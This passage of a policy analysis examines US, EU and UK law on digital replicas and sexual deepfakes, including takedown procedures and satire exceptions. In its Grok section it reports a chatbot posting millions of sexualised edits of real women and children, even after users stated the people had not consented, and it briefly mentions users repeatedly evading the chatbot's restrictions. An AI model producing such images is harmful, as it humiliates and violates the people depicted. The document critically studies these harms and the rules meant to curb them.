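The sentence in section 3344 that lets parents consent for minors does not cover adults who cannot consent. The committee's version of NO FAKES requires adults to sign their own licences, so the guardian of a man who cannot consent might be unable to sign for him unless a court allowed it. This would prevent a relative from selling his voice, but could also stop his daughter from licensing a clone of it to read stories he had written for his grandchildren.

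He could avoid much of this by recording his voice soon after the diagnosis and writing down who may use it, for what, and who can end the permission. That document might conflict with how he feels later. If he approved the stories but becomes frightened whenever he hears himself speaking from a tablet, his daughter should turn it off around him, even if he no longer has the capacity to withdraw his consent.

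## Removal on request, and depictions that need no permission

A person who never agreed to a replica can still object once it is online. If the law only allows objections afterwards, that person has to find the replica and write to every site that hosts it. A law that requires permission beforehand gives most of the work to the people who want the replica, because the user has to reach the depicted person and a careful toolmaker checks the answer.

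Requesting removal can take a lot of work. Loti AI, a company that looks for replicas of its clients, found more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of Paris Hilton and helped remove more than 60,000, UA.News reported. Hilton is the company's head of advocacy, so both have an interest in publicising the figures. Even at five minutes each, 100,000 removal requests would take one person over 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

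Objecting afterwards does have advantages. The person depicted can judge the finished video instead of a description of it, and others can publish things that the person would never approve, such as satire.

### The Take It Down Act

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created a crime and a removal procedure. The crime is knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person online without their consent. It extends to "digital forgeries", meaning computer-made intimate images that a reasonable person couldn't tell from authentic ones. If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors also have to prove three things:

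- The publisher intended harm or caused it.
- The person hadn't voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image isn't a matter of public concern.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

The act defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. In a prosecution, proof that someone agreed to let an intimate image be made, or sent it to somebody, doesn't establish that they agreed to let it be published. So a woman who lets her boyfriend make an explicit replica of her has not, by doing so, agreed to let him post it.

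The removal procedure applies to websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent, but not to email or broadband providers. The depicted person, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request with the image's location, contact details and a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the publication wasn't consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set this up, so the duty wasn't yet in force when users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people in January 2026.

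Only intimate images count. A cloned voice that insults an employer doesn't qualify, and neither does a fully clothed replica in an advertisement.

Within that subject, the removal procedure covers more than the crime does, because the person making the request doesn't have to show any harm and there is no exception for matters of public concern. The act gives the person who posted the image no way to contest its removal, and sets no specific penalty for false requests. A platform that removes an apparently unlawful image in good faith isn't liable even if the image turns out to be lawful, but ignoring a valid request can cost it up to $53,088 per violation.

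Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that nonconsensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship". That phrase seems too strong for a procedure that leaves most political and artistic speech alone. But the act's 48-hour deadline leaves little time to find out whether an adult performer agreed to a video, so a false request may well succeed. Congress could have kept the deadline and added an appeal, since restoring a lawful image a week late usually does much less damage than leaving a fake one up for a week.

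#### Enforcement so far

The week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent reminders to fifteen companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). He asked for more than the act requires. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* reports that he wanted platforms to number each removal request, explain refusals and consider technology that stops removed images from reappearing.

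The FTC also warned twelve "nudify" websites, which make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The FTC told the sites to comply immediately but added that its letter wasn't a formal finding that they had broken the law. The agency announced in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that it was investigating violations. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for people whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours.

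There is less information about prosecutions. Developments Today's *A federal anti-deepfake regime is moving from statute to platform enforcement* relays a report that the first person convicted under the act, a man from Columbus, Ohio, had used more than 120 AI platforms and models. If so, no single toolmaker's consent check could have done much to stop him.

Victims can't sue under the act. They depend on federal prosecutors to pursue the person who posted the image and on the FTC to pursue the platform. The stalled DEFIANCE Act would let them sue the people who make or distribute sexual deepfakes. In November 2026, Hilton said her team had found sexual deepfakes online of 83 of the 156 women in Congress, CBS News reported. The count doesn't show how many of the women had asked for removal, so it doesn't measure whether platforms comply, but many of these images were still available six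 months after the deadline.

### Finding the copies

People who enroll in YouTube's likeness detection supply a government ID and a short video of their face, and software looks for that face in other people's uploads. They review the possible matches and can ask YouTube to remove any of them. YouTube then decides each request under its privacy rules, which can allow parody.

In October 2025, YouTube opened the tool to members of its Partner Program, who earn money from their videos. In March 2026 it began a pilot for government officials, political candidates and journalists. These people are more likely than most to have strangers copy them, but an office worker with no channel could not enrol under either scheme. The tool searched only YouTube, and at first it looked only for faces, so it would have missed a cloned voice.

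Face matching can't distinguish a replica from a genuine clip, or an authorised replica from an unauthorised one, so a person still has to watch the matches. Handing over face data, as in an identity check, is a reasonable exchange for a performer who finds new fakes every week, but less so for someone who has never found any.

### The NO FAKES procedure

The NO FAKES Act would extend removal on request to digital replicas in general. Suppose a woman discovers that a former co-worker has posted a video in which a replica of her insults their employer. Under the committee's version in the U.S. Senate text, the procedure would run as follows:

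1. She sends a signed notice to the agent whom the platform has named for this purpose. The notice identifies her and the video, and gives her contact details. It also states her good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that none of the bill's exceptions applies.
2. The platform removes the video as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible". There is no 48-hour limit.
3. The platform tells her and the co-worker that it has removed the video. If it mainly hosts users' uploads, it also has to remove later uploads with the same digital fingerprint.
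4. The co-worker can send a counter-notice. He has to claim that the video isn't a replica, that he had permission, or that an exception or another legal defence applies.
5. If the platform wants to restore the video, it sends her a copy of the counter-notice and waits at least 14 days. If she sues, the video stays down.

A digital fingerprint is an identifier that software computes from a file. The usual method, a cryptographic hash function, turns the file into a short string of characters. Identical files produce the same string, but even a small change to a file produces a different one. Platforms could use another technique, but it would have to make false matches practically impossible. That requirement protects unrelated videos from being matched by mistake, but a copy that someone has cropped or compressed may not match.

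The matching duty also covers only copies uploaded after the platform has processed the notice. If forty people reposted the video before the woman found it, she has to report those forty copies as well. The Take It Down Act is broader because it requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know of, regardless of when they were uploaded.

Fingerprint matching also doesn't account for context. If a journalist uploads the same file with a caption explaining that it is fake, the fingerprint still matches, even though the news exception may protect the journalist.

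#### Getting a video restored

The bill doesn't require a platform to restore a video, although according to a summary on Mondaq (2026), the platform restores the content if nobody sues within 14 days. The bill sets rules for a platform that "opts to" restore a video, and the 14 days are a minimum with no maximum. The procedure is modelled on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which governs copyright takedowns and is stricter. Under the DMCA, a platform must restore material within 14 business days of a counter-notice, unless the complainant sues, to keep its protection from claims by the person who posted it.

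The NO FAKES Act requires much more of the poster than of the complainant. The poster must sign a counter-notice by hand in front of a notary, whereas the DMCA accepts an electronic signature, as the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, points out in *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*.

| | To have a video removed | To have it restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | Physical or electronic | Physical, before a notary |
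| Statement under penalty of perjury | Only by a representative, about their authority to act | That the removal was a mistake |
| Who receives the sender's contact details | The platform | The platform, and the complainant if the platform plans to restore the video |
| Agreement to a federal court's jurisdiction | No | Yes |
| Minimum penalty for a knowing falsehood | $25,000 | $25,000 |

Either side would owe more than $25,000 if the other's losses and legal costs exceeded that amount. Failing to consider in good faith whether an exception applies counts as a knowing falsehood, but an honest mistake after real thought does not. This rule should discourage companies from sending notices automatically.

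The penalties are the same for both sides but probably wouldn't deter them equally. A private individual who posts an unauthorised replica owes at least $5,000, and defending it with a false counter-notice could add another $25,000. Someone who has made a lawful parody but can't afford a lawyer may sensibly decide not to contest its removal.

#### Identifying an anonymous poster

If the woman doesn't know who posted the video, she can ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the account holder. She needs a copy of her notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration that she will use the name only to protect her rights under the bill. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena. She doesn't have to sue first, and no judge considers whether the video might be satire.

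This would help someone being harassed by an anonymous account, but also a politician who wants to know which of his employees made fun of him. If he then fires the employee, his sworn declaration may get him into trouble, but only after he has learned the employee's name.

### Depictions that need no permission

If everyone could veto realistic depictions of themselves, politicians could block ridicule and criminals could block films about their crimes. The First Amendment limits how far US law can go toward such a veto. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against a well-known preacher who sought damages for distress caused by a crude parody advertisement. The Court noted that readers couldn't reasonably have taken the parody as fact, but people could more reasonably take some AI replicas as fact.

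The U.S. Senate bill has exceptions for:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage, if the replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it
- documentaries and historical or biographical works, even with some fictionalisation, unless the replica creates a false impression that the work is authentic and the person took part in it
- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, if the use is "consistent with the public interest"
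- fleeting or negligible uses
- advertisements for such works, if the replica is relevant to the work

None of the exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas. The exceptions allow a use because other people's interest in speaking and hearing outweighs the person's claim to decide, and they don't assume that the person agreed or would have agreed.

Suppose a comedian posts a video in which a replica of a senator thanks an oil company for writing her speeches, and labels it as AI satire. The comedian doesn't need the senator's permission. The label helps to show that the comedian was joking and not deceiving anyone, but the bill expressly rules out disclaimers as a defence. The phrase "consistent with the public interest" is a weakness in the bill because it could lead a court to consider whether the joke was worth making.

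Biographical films are mostly exempt as well. The producers of a film about a living singer could use a replica of her at twenty, having an argument with her manager that nobody recorded. But they would lose the exception if they passed the scene off as a rediscovered home video. They would probably also need a licence to have her cloned voice sing on the soundtrack, because the exception doesn't cover replicas in musical recordings set to film, except to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

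In 2018, a California appeals court rejected the actress Olivia de Havilland's claim over a television series in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her, and held that the makers hadn't needed her permission. The ruling supports the exception for biographical works, but viewers of the series knew they were watching Zeta-Jones. People watching a replica may not know that it is one, which is a good reason for the rule against false impressions.

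None of the exceptions covers an undisclosed fake endorsement, such as an advertisement that shows a real cardiologist recommending a supplement she has never heard of. Adding "made with AI" wouldn't change that. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial advertising, so a ban on such ads is also easy to defend constitutionally.

The case is harder if the replica endorses a candidate for governor. A realistic false endorsement still isn't satire, but political speech gets the strongest constitutional protection, and courts are wary of letting governments punish false campaign statements.

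### Removal before anyone weighs the exception

Three Republican senators, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, let NO FAKES advance from committee but wanted more protection for speech. Lee worried that it might "inadvertently chill free speech", Roll Call reported. Cruz, who had introduced the Take It Down Act, was particularly concerned about political satire, according to Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026). He cited AI-generated campaign advertisements of Spencer Pratt, a former reality star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles. The Electronic Frontier Foundation signed a coalition letter against the bill as written, according to S&P Global.

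The technology trade group NetChoice told Roll Call that the bill gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the senator complains about the comedian's video, and the platform is 95% sure that it is satire. If the platform leaves the video up and turns out to be wrong, it owes at least $25,000, even if it has otherwise tried to follow the rules. The expected cost of leaving it up is therefore at least 5% of $25,000, or $1,250, before legal fees. Few short videos earn that much, and removing one costs the platform almost nothing.

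Under the bill, a platform that reasonably believed a video wasn't a digital replica would owe only actual damages. The bill offers no similar relief to a platform that recognised a replica but reasonably believed it was satire.

The delay can also keep satire offline until after an election. If the senator complains on 26 October and the comedian finds a notary the next day, the video can return on 10 November at the earliest, which is too late if the election is on 3 November.

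The sponsors reply that they have dealt with the problem. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Marsha Blackburn as saying they had "excluded commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody content from being removed". Her office describes the counter-notice as a way to protect free speech, and Chris Coons called the bill a "real compromise".

Blackburn's description is accurate for a lawsuit but not for a removal. The comedian would probably win in court, but a platform keeps its full protection only if it removes the video after a valid notice. To make the notice valid, the senator only has to state that she believes no exception applies. The penalty for false notices is a safeguard, but it applies only after the removal, and only if the comedian can show that the senator knew she was wrong or never seriously considered the exceptions.

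The bill could fix much of this without weakening its protection for the woman in the office video. It could reduce liability for platforms that reasonably believe an exception applies, let both sides sign electronically, and require platforms to restore videos by a fixed date if nobody sues. Quick removal makes the most sense for sexual images, where delay does the most harm and the exceptions don't apply.

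### What courts have let stand

The best-known US ruling on political deepfakes is *Kohls v. Bonta*. In 2024, Christopher Kohls made a mock campaign ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris and labelled it as parody. California then passed two laws on deceptive election content. AB 2839 let people sue over such content and required labels on satire, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content.

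Judge John Mendez, of the federal court in Sacramento, blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024. The label the law required would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025, Mendez struck down the law under the First Amendment because the state had less restrictive options, such as defamation law and letting other people answer a false video with the facts. He also ruled against AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230's protection for platforms.

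In 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota refused to block the state's ban on election deepfakes while Kohls and a state legislator challenged it. One reason was that Kohls's labelled parodies didn't seem to fall under the ban, which covers only fakes a reasonable person would believe. The judge didn't decide whether the ban was constitutional, so the case is only weak evidence that a narrower law would survive a court challenge.

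Laws on intimate images have fared better in court. The highest courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld statutes against publishing such images without consent, largely because the statutes were narrow and protected privacy. Those cases concerned real images. As Benn argues, a fake image reveals nothing about a person's private life, so courts may need a different reason to uphold the rules on fakes, such as the humiliation these images cause.

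NO FAKES differs from the California laws in ways that would help it in court. It protects a person's control over their own replica instead of punishing falsehood in general, and its satire exception doesn't require a label. As an intellectual property law, it would also fall outside Section 230. Courts could therefore uphold the right itself but still object to a procedure that keeps lawful satire offline for two weeks before a judge has seen it.

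## Generators that make no consent check

A consent check can spare people from having to request removals, but only in the product that runs it. A man who wants a fake nude of a colleague can look for a product without a check. He might find a general image generator whose owner has chosen not to ask about permission, an app built to undress people in photographs, or a model he can download and run on his own computer.

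A company that runs a general-purpose generator could add a consent check within a week. The owner of an app that makes no check could also add one, but would probably lose most of the app's customers. When a generator is a file on someone's own laptop, nobody else can add a check to it.

### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to undress real women and children in photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. Users only had to give Grok's public X account a picture and a short request, and it would post the altered picture publicly. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" on 5 January about a sexualised image of herself, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* in The New York Times (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

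Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, separately estimated how many were sexualised.

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
| --- | --- | --- |
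| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women and children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3 million of 4.6 million |

The nonprofit found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With a random sample that large, chance would shift the estimate of three million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 images, and the true number could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000.

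The definitions create more uncertainty than the sampling. Both organisations used software to classify the images, and the nonprofit counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. A third analyst, Genevieve Oh, put the share at 85%, TechSpot (2026) reported. The nonprofit also didn't assess whether people had consented to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Musk's bikini picture would fit its definition, although he clearly didn't object to it. The number of sexualised images made without consent is therefore unknown, though the complaints suggest it was very large.

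An X spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot. As with a consent tick box, this made the user responsible for having the depicted person's permission.

#### What xAI changed

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation on X to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Paying users could still undress people in pictures, as Futurism (2026) pointed out, and Grok's website remained free. Under further limits that X set on 14 January, Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, and Grok would block such pictures wherever they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

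Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The separate Grok app and website still let users make sexual content in private. Reuters later found that Grok would make sexualised images of people even when users told it the people had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). By mid-June, WIRED had reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women (cited in *Traces of Abuse*, 2026).

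The Reuters result is the most damaging because the user had already told Grok whether the person consented, so Grok didn't need to verify anything.

xAI restricted what the pictures could show, but none of these changes involved asking the person pictured. Such restrictions protect strangers whom a company has no way to contact, but they require it to decide which clothes count as revealing. In October, xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, stopped users in Britain from making, viewing or sharing pornography with the standalone chatbot.

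#### The investigations

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. It is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to its service, and whether it removed such content quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In October, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had complied. If it believes X broke the rules, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision.

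The European Commission began its own investigation later in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), one issue is whether X should have sent the Commission a risk report on Grok's functions before deploying them. The law scholar Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and that X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission still hadn't reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December.

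Eleven months is far longer than the nine days in which Grok posted most of the images. Both investigations mainly concern how X managed risk, so the regulators could rule against X without deciding whose permission an image generator needs.

### A voice from a photograph

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reacted faster to the problem of voices generated from photographs. In February 2026, the technology journalist Pan Tianhong uploaded a photograph of his face to its new video generator, Seedance 2.0. The generator gave him a voice nearly identical to his own, although he had supplied no recording, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). The generator also recreated his office and the back of his body. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reported that ByteDance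 restricted the feature within three days of the model's release.

Since a photograph contains no voice, the model had most likely learned Pan's face and voice together from his many online videos. If so, a photograph of someone who rarely appears in online videos would probably have produced a stranger's voice. But a service that asks for consent only when a user uploads a recording would not ask before cloning the voice of someone like Pan from a photograph.

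When ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0 to developers abroad in April, users could "complete facial authorization" through a console, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026). How much this protects people depends on whether the person pictured must give the authorisation or the customer can do so for them.

### Undressing apps and downloadable models

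A nudification app takes a photograph of a clothed person, estimates the outline of the body and generates a naked body in its place. Euronews (2026) reported more than 705 million worldwide downloads of deepfake pornography apps. That figure doesn't measure how many pictures were made or how many people used the apps, since one person may try several.

Other people download a model and run it themselves. A general image model may be unable to produce a particular woman's likeness, so someone retrains it on pictures of her and publishes the resulting variant. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study from the Oxford Internet Institute, identified almost 35,000 variants depicting real people on model-sharing sites, mostly on Civitai. They had been downloaded just under 15 million times since November 2022. Their descriptions and other metadata suggested that many were meant for making sexual images.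 The sites' terms ostensibly prohibited such material, but the study found loopholes and weak enforcement.

On average, people downloaded each variant about 430 times. The study could not count the images people made with them, and it missed variants kept private or shared in closed groups.

In May 2025, Civitai banned content depicting real people. The news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to makers of pornography of real people, in an article cited by *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). The ban made the model variants used to make it harder to find, but Civitai couldn't delete copies people already had.

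The people in these pictures are often not famous. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, describes a shift from celebrities towards ordinary people. It argues that earlier research overlooked the shift because fakes of ordinary people are scattered, spread less widely and attract less public attention. Users on 4chan also ask others to make pictures for them, so the man in the earlier example wouldn't need to know how to run a model.

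### What the EU ban requires

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned some of these systems under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. That consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous" (quoted in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), as under the GDPR. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

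The rules apply to three groups:

- Companies may not release a system in the EU for the purpose of making such content.
- Companies that release a system for other purposes must take "reasonable and adequate safety measures" if such content is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.
- Deployers, meaning those who use a system under their own authority, may not use it to make such content.

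A general-purpose generator can probably comply without asking anyone for consent if it refuses to make sexual images of real people. But a company that wants to let adult performers make explicit replicas of themselves must distinguish a performer who agreed from a woman whose ex-boyfriend uploaded her holiday photos, which it can't do with a tick box.

The rule for general systems is stricter than the NO FAKES Act's safe harbour, which would protect a general toolmaker that checked nothing. But the rule covers only intimate content. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis, with no intimate parts visible and usually no sexual activity, so a large share of the three million images might have been lawful under the ban. The ban also doesn't cover cloned voices used for fraud, such as a call asking a grandmother for bail money.

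A man who uses AI to make a nude of his colleague for himself probably doesn't break the ban either. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts individuals who use a system in a "purely personal non-professional activity", as with the AI Act's labelling duty. He may still face punishment under other laws, but the ban mainly targets whoever supplied the software.

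National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. People can complain to them or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies don't yet know exactly which safety measures will count as adequate.

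Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed another rule when it had yet to enforce the Digital Services Act against X. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, wanted to tackle the technology instead of reprimanding platforms, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Vergnolle has a strong case on Grok, since X already had to assess its risks. But the duties she relies on apply only to very large platforms, not small nudification sites. If a site's owner lives outside the EU and ignores a fine, blocking the site's apps and search results may achieve more.

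#### British rules

Britain's Online Safety Act deals mainly with what people encounter online. If a user posts an AI image on X, the act treats it like any other post. The act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, doesn't search several websites and can't generate pornography, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026). It does cover nudification sites because they make pornography, and Ofcom has fined one for lacking robust age checks. An operator could meet the age-check duty by confirming that every user is an adult, without checking whether the women in the photographs consented.

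In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with it. In December 2025, the government announced a criminal offence for creating or supplying nudification tools, which is closer to the EU's approach.

### Would people just use another tool?

Many models are free to download, so consent checks on commercial products might only annoy honest customers. *Deepfakes on Demand* describes the open models behind many of the variants as high quality and easy to adapt, so commercial companies can't assume that theirs make better pictures. Some offenders switch readily between tools, as the first man convicted under the Take It Down Act reportedly did.

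But free models were already available in December 2025, when Grok's output rose fourteenfold in nine days. If people had only switched tools, output elsewhere should have fallen by millions of images, and it is hard to think of a place that had so many. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At the newspaper's estimated rate of 200,000 sexualised images a day, Grok made that many images in a little over five hours. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than a picture, but the difference is very large. Most people who made these images with Grok had probably never made one before, and did so because they only had to type one sentence and many others were doing it.

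The fall after 8 January suggests that payment matters too, but this evidence is weaker. The figures cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. Some users may have moved to the free website, where nobody could count their images, and others may have lost interest. To measure displacement properly, someone would have to track what the same users did after a restriction.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* also cites a January 404 Media article about a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly got around Grok's restrictions. This shows that a restriction can fail, but it also counts against the idea that free models are a perfect substitute, because people who could easily have used one had little reason to keep evading Grok's restrictions. Similarly, most of the culprits in the voice-cloning cases Brookman described to the Senate had used commercial tools.

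Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the EU ban to make such content harder to create and to push large companies towards better safeguards, Entrevue reported. This is realistic, even though the ban won't affect a man who has already downloaded a model of his colleague. A teenager who would have typed a request under a classmate's photo may not look for a model to download.
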